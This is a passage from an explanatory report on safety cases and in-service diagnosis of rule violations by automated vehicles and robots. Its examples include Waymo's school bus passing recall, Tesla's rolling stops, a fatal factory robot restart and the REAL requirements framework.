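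Several standards apply to different parts of such a case. UL 4600 covers the assessment of an automated vehicle's whole safety case but sets no crash rate that the vehicle must achieve. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera can't make out a pedestrian against low sun, so it is most relevant to the claim about detection. ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, so it is relevant to the learned components. Liu and colleagues object that these standards assess the vehicle's functions and not how it drives among other road users. A developer could fill that gap by using results from Liu and colleagues' tests as evidence in the safety case.

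Vehicles that take spoken or written instructions need additional claims. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) provides two reusable patterns for cars driven by vision-language-action models. Developers use the first to argue that the car rejects dangerous instructions, such as an order to reverse when a pedestrian is behind it, and the second to argue that it accepts adequate ones. Both are needed, because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. Developers work through situations such as junctions, lane changes and overtaking, since the same instruction can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another.

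Yu and colleagues applied the patterns to SimLingo, a research system that drives in a simulator. They report no test results for how it handles instructions, so the example shows which claims a developer would have to support, but not whether they are true of SimLingo. They require it to accept safe instructions partly because it would otherwise collect too many penalty points on a benchmark, which may not matter to passengers.

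### Whether the argument only confirms a decision already made

The main criticism of safety cases is that people write them to show that a system is safe, so they look for evidence that supports that conclusion. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. Hawkins summarises her objections as confirmation bias, arguments that developers write after the design is finished, and paperwork that has no effect on the system. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

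The loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 shows how much damage a poor safety case can do. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official review, recalled that the Nimrod safety case produced a great deal of paper to show that the aircraft was safe "when manifestly it was not". The safety case started from the assumption that the aircraft was safe, and it missed obvious risks. His review recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases".

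Defenders accept part of this criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the premise that developers only ever write safety cases at the end, but regard confirmation bias as a credible concern. In Hawkins's procedure, developers stop after each layer of the argument, look for ways it could be wrong and deal with them before continuing. Independent reviewers then examine the result. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends that developers search systematically for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false, and record them in the case. Developers can also write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. The paper also warns that excessive caution can fill a case with unnecessary evidence and cause good systems to be rejected.

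Some researchers also want to express confidence as a number. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) combine probabilities from the evidence into a value for the main claim, but only once the argument is sound. The order matters because multiplying five probabilities of 0.99 gives 0.95 even if the argument omits the most dangerous hazard.

These replies are reasonable, but they come largely from people who develop safety-case methods, and a procedure for finding objections can become paperwork too. Hawkins is also a co-author of AMLAS-RL. The example in AMLAS-RL offers some support for independent challenge, because the hidden tests found a weakness that the developers had missed, though the researchers designed both sets of tests. Stronger evidence would come from comparing how many hazards were discovered only after deployment in projects that used such challenges and in projects that didn't.

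An assessor can still look for signs that a team started from its conclusion and built the argument to fit. The acceptance criterion may be dated later than the test results, or the team may cite one successful test campaign without mentioning the versions that failed. Another sign is a list of possible objections that have all been closed without any change to the design. For the delivery vehicle, a team that wanted to confirm its decision could have reported the 500 random trials and left out the 250 that started near the obstacle.

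## Finding out in service whether the requirement or the system was wrong

Even a car or robot that passed every test will sometimes break a rule in service. The developer then has to find out whether the system failed to follow the requirement or the requirement was wrong, because the two faults need different fixes. Retraining on a wrong requirement only teaches the policy to follow it more closely, and rewriting the requirement won't help if the cause was a camera that missed a traffic light.

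### Diagnosing a single violation

There are five common explanations when a machine breaks a rule in service. The rule may be missing from the requirements list, its formula may not match the law, another rule may have outranked it, the policy may have learned it poorly, or the machine may have misperceived the situation. An engineer can distinguish most of these by comparing the formula's result on the true scene with its result on the values the machine's software held at the time.

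| Explanation | Result on the true scene | Result on the software's values | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | No formula to evaluate | No formula to evaluate | Add the requirement |
| Mistranslated rule | Kept, although the machine broke the law | Usually kept | Correct the formula |
| Misperceived situation | Broken | Kept | Improve the sensing, or the response to doubt |
| Outranked rule | Broken | Broken | Change the ranking |
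| Poorly learned rule | Broken | Broken | Retrain the policy or add a shield |

The results in the last two rows are identical, so engineers need an experiment to tell these faults apart. Suppose a car ran a red light with an ambulance behind it. An engineer can replay the scene in a simulator without the ambulance. If the car now stops, the rule about making way for ambulances probably outranked the rule about red lights. If it still drives through, the policy has probably learned the rule about red lights poorly. For an end-to-end network, this may be the only way to tell, because there is no record of which rule the network applied.

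Faults can also combine. For example, a perception error can trigger a rule that takes priority over the correct one. An engineer who stops at the first explanation will fix only one of the faults.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about its cars and school buses, is a useful checklist of the records a diagnosis needs. NHTSA asked for video from 30 seconds before to 30 seconds after each violation, and a rendering of the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users. The video helps establish the true scene, and the rendering shows much of the information the software was using. NHTSA also asked for the software version, the time of any request for remote help, and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate a violation rate.

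### Waymo and stopped school buses

Section 545.066 of the Texas Transportation Code requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has stopped and is showing its visual signals. They must wait until the bus moves off, its driver waves them on or the signals end. Drivers on a separate roadway, for instance beyond a physical barrier, don't have to stop. In temporal logic, with G for "always", the core of the rule is

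$$G\,(\text{bus stopped} \land \text{signals active} \land \text{same roadway} \land \lnot\,\text{waved on} \Rightarrow \lnot\,\text{passing})$$

NHTSA began investigating Waymo on 17 October 2025, after a media report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a Waymo car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm. NHTSA had only this one report, but Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so it considered similar earlier incidents highly likely.

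Waymo gives its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, which include school buses. In mid-September 2025 it widely deployed a software release that changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. Some cars that were stopping for a bus then calculated that they were impeding it, or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way.

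This fault combined a wrong ranking of duties with wrong predictions. The duty to stay stopped ranked below the duty not to impede priority vehicles, but this had no visible effect until the new predictions made the predicate "impeding a priority vehicle" true next to a stopped bus. Waymo says its remedy stops the software from prioritising the second duty over the first. This is more robust than correcting the predictions alone, because the car should then stay stopped even when a prediction is wrong. The case also shows why developers should retest every driving rule after an update, including rules that seem unrelated to the component they changed.

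Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise in the rate of such events. Waymo installed the fix on its cars between 5 and 17 November. By its count, the behaviour had led to 12 citations and no collisions. On 10 December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles.

The public record doesn't show whether reinforcement learning produced the behaviour. Waymo uses it to train its driving model, but the recall report doesn't mention training. The ranking could have come from a reward, hand-written code or both.

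### The violations after the fix

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. The Austin school district soon disagreed, having counted five violations after Waymo told it on 5 November that the update was in place. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, since the installation took until 17 November. That is less likely to explain the later violations. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the total since the start of the school year to 24.

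The district had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles of all kinds, so Waymo's share was tiny. But an assistant chief of the district's police pointed out that about 98 per cent of people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because a fleet meets many more buses than a single driver does. However, the cars share software, so Waymo can correct all of them after one citation.

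In early December the district had lent Waymo seven buses of different makes and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district's transport director said another two or three violations followed. This isn't surprising, because such a short test can show little. Even if each car had approached a bus every two minutes without a mistake, the 240 approaches would only have shown that the violation rate was probably below 1.25 per cent.

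On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the software fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the fix. Opening a recall query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. Citing the notice itself, Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that NHTSA listed eight citations from the Austin district but kept the total number of incidents confidential.

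Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. If that is accurate, it is fairly good evidence of improvement in Austin, where every school bus has cameras. The cars had been committing at least one violation per school week in December and early January, and at that rate, about 20 school weeks without a citation would be extremely unlikely. However, the cars may also be meeting fewer buses, for example because Waymo changed their routes. A lack of citations is weaker evidence where buses have no cameras.

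The recall may also have addressed only one of several causes. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that schools in Atlanta had recorded nine violations since May 2025. The release that Waymo blames dates from August, so it can't explain any earlier violations. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* quotes Waymo as saying it had collected data with the district on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that Waymo was also looking at how its cars recognise the signals.

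### A correct rule with a false predicate

As far as the published facts show, one of the later violations had little to do with how the rules were ranked. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus.

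The road had five lanes and no divider, so the exception for separate roadways didn't apply. If the agent's reply set the predicate for active signals, the two evaluations of the formula come out as follows:

| Predicate | True scene | Car's values after the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Bus stopped | True | True |
| Signals active | True | False |
| Same roadway | True | True |
| Waved on | False | False |
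| Passing | True | True |
| Result | Rule broken | Rule kept |

The formula is correct, but a car that follows it will still pass the bus. A shield that uses the same false value will also allow the car to pass. Retraining the policy to stop for active signals wouldn't help either, because the car had already stopped.

The question may be part of the problem. It asks about two things at once, so "No" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals are off. A wrong "No" is also much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it sends the car past children boarding a bus instead of making it wait for perhaps a minute. A better design might therefore keep the car stopped whenever its cameras suggest active signals, whatever the agent replies. Nearly six weeks earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo for the criteria that the car or a remote assistant uses to decide that the car may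 proceed.

Five other vehicles passed the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

A developer can't leave a fleet unchanged for that long, but it can restrict where or when the fleet drives. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when its buses were running, and Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). After problems with construction zones in 2026, Waymo did restrict freeway driving until it had found the causes, according to a recall report published by NHTSA. The report says Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, nine days after it had started to install new software. A pause in Austin would have inconvenienced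 passengers for several hours a day, but it would have protected the students while the cause was uncertain.

### Tesla's rolling stops

In 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles with a test version of Full Self-Driving because of a faulty specification. One feature let the cars roll at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) through junctions with stop signs on every approach. Tesla had set conditions for this, including that the car detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and that every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The software did what its designers had specified, but the law requires a full stop.

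A formula built from Tesla's conditions would hold in both evaluations, but every rolling stop would violate one built from the law. This puts the case in the second row of the diagnosis table, although Tesla added the exception on purpose rather than by mistranslating the law. The pattern in the logs would also differ from Waymo's. Violations would occur at most quiet junctions of this type, at speeds just below 5.6 mph, regardless of the light or the software's predictions. Tesla removed the feature with a software update.

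NHTSA opened a broader inquiry, covering about 2.9 million vehicles, in October 2025 after reports that Full Self-Driving had run red lights and entered lanes for oncoming traffic. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* cites 58 incident reports behind the inquiry, and by December 2025 NHTSA had counted at least 80. Some of the complaints allege that the car's display showed the wrong signal. The display can help an investigator locate the fault, because a car that displays green at a red light has misperceived the signal, whereas if it displays red and drives on, the fault is more likely to be in the ranking of the rules or in the training.

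### A fatal restart in a factory

In June 2016 a robot killed a 20-year-old woman at Ajin USA, a car-parts factory in Alabama. According to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, the line had stopped and she entered a robot station with colleagues to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted abruptly and crushed her. OSHA proposed penalties of about $2.5 million, mostly against Ajin. It found that the company hadn't used procedures to keep machines from starting during servicing and hadn't provided the locks they require.

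OSHA's findings concern the employer's procedures and equipment, not a malfunction of the robot. Federal rules already required employers to isolate a machine's energy before anyone services it, but the employer had not applied them. A robot that restarts once a fault has cleared may be following its program exactly. The restart condition must also require that nobody is in the station, and the station needs a reliable way to establish this. A lock that each worker attaches to the power switch and removes on leaving does this without a sensor.

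The same diagnosis would apply if the robot had a learned policy. The policy determines how the arm moves once the arm has power, so retraining the policy wouldn't affect whether the arm gets power while someone is inside.

### Checking the rules on logged drives

Companies have to report only some violations to regulators. US employers must report a death at work to OSHA within eight hours, and an amputation or a hospital admission within 24. They don't have to report a robot that restarts while a worker is inside its cell but doesn't hit them. For automated cars, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires reports of certain crashes. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report within five days. Passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone doesn't have to be reported under the order, and NHTSA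 learned of the Atlanta incident from the media.

Developers therefore need to look for violations themselves, and the new UN rules will also require them to monitor their vehicles in service. A monitor is a program that evaluates the formal rules on recorded drives. It picks out the encounters in which a rule applied, calculates the predicates and the rule's result for each encounter, and groups the violations by software version, place and situation. If the recording is too poor to decide a predicate, the monitor should return "unknown" and send the case to a person, because counting it as compliance would hide the situations in which the sensors perform poorly.

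A monitor that uses only the car's own predicates would have reported no violation on 12 January. The predicate values need to come from another source, at least for a sample of encounters. A larger network can analyse the recording afterwards, including the frames from when the car was closest to the bus. The bus cameras in Austin are better because they don't depend on the car. A contractor's software selects possible violations, its staff filter them, and the district's police decide which ones to cite.

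Monitors also need a threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose a fleet encounters stopped buses 5,000 times a week and normally commits one violation per 10,000 encounters, or one every two weeks on average. At that rate, four or more violations in one week would happen by chance about once in 11 years, so four in the week after a software update are a strong reason to withdraw the update. If a rule allows no exceptions, each violation also needs its own diagnosis.

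### Turning a failure into a new requirement

Once engineers know the cause, they can turn the violation into a regression test, which they repeat on every later version. For the encounter of 12 January, they might vary the scene with seven makes of bus, two directions of approach, four lane layouts, three kinds of lighting, and a right or wrong reply from the remote assistant. That gives 336 cases, and the car should wait in all of them. These tests show whether a known fault has returned, but not how often the car breaks the rule on the road. If engineers also retrain the policy on examples of the failure, they should keep some of the cases out of the training data.

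Bennaceur and colleagues have organised this work into a framework called REAL (Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn - and Fail). It treats each failure as a counterexample to the claim that the system meets its requirement under the stated assumptions. Engineers group similar failures and name the obstacle behind each group, such as "pedestrian too small". They then decide whether to change the training data, the model, the surrounding system, or the requirement or its assumptions. After each change they search for failures again, because a repair can cause a new fault elsewhere.

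For the simulated braking system that missed small children, Bennaceur and colleagues tried several repairs:

| Repair | What they changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A larger detection network | 17% more accurate, but the car still braked too late at short distances |
| Data | 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions in previously failing cases fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather |
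| Data | 50 labelled failures | Almost no effect |
| System | Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% |
| Requirement | Explicit limits for visibility, delay and confidence | A clearer statement of what the system guarantees |

They attribute the late braking with the larger network to its longer computing time. But the network took only 1.6 milliseconds longer per image, and a car at 50 km/h travels about two centimetres in that time, so there was probably another cause. The 8 per cent figure comes from two collisions in 25 runs, which is too few runs for a precise rate. The experiments also involve only one learned detector and no reinforcement learning. They are more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence of how much it improves safety.

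An analyst applying the method to 12 January would name an obstacle such as "the remote assistant gives a wrong answer". Waymo could collect more images of bus signals so that its cars need to ask less often. It could also change the system so that a "No" alone can't release the car, or add a requirement stating who may release a car from the duty to wait and on what evidence. The original list could easily have lacked that requirement, because the traffic code was written for a driver who sees the bus directly.

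Changing the requirement is the riskiest of these repairs because it can hide a failure without correcting the system's behaviour. REAL sets aside failures that arise outside the operational design domain, such as those in extreme fog, but counts failures in 50 per cent fog as valid. People have to choose that boundary, and a developer under pressure could move it until a partly hidden stop arm counts as out of scope, even though its cars still meet partly hidden stop arms every school day. If a change to the requirement turns a recorded violation into a pass, the people who asked for the rule should have to approve the change, and the operator has to keep its vehicles out of any conditions the new version excludes.
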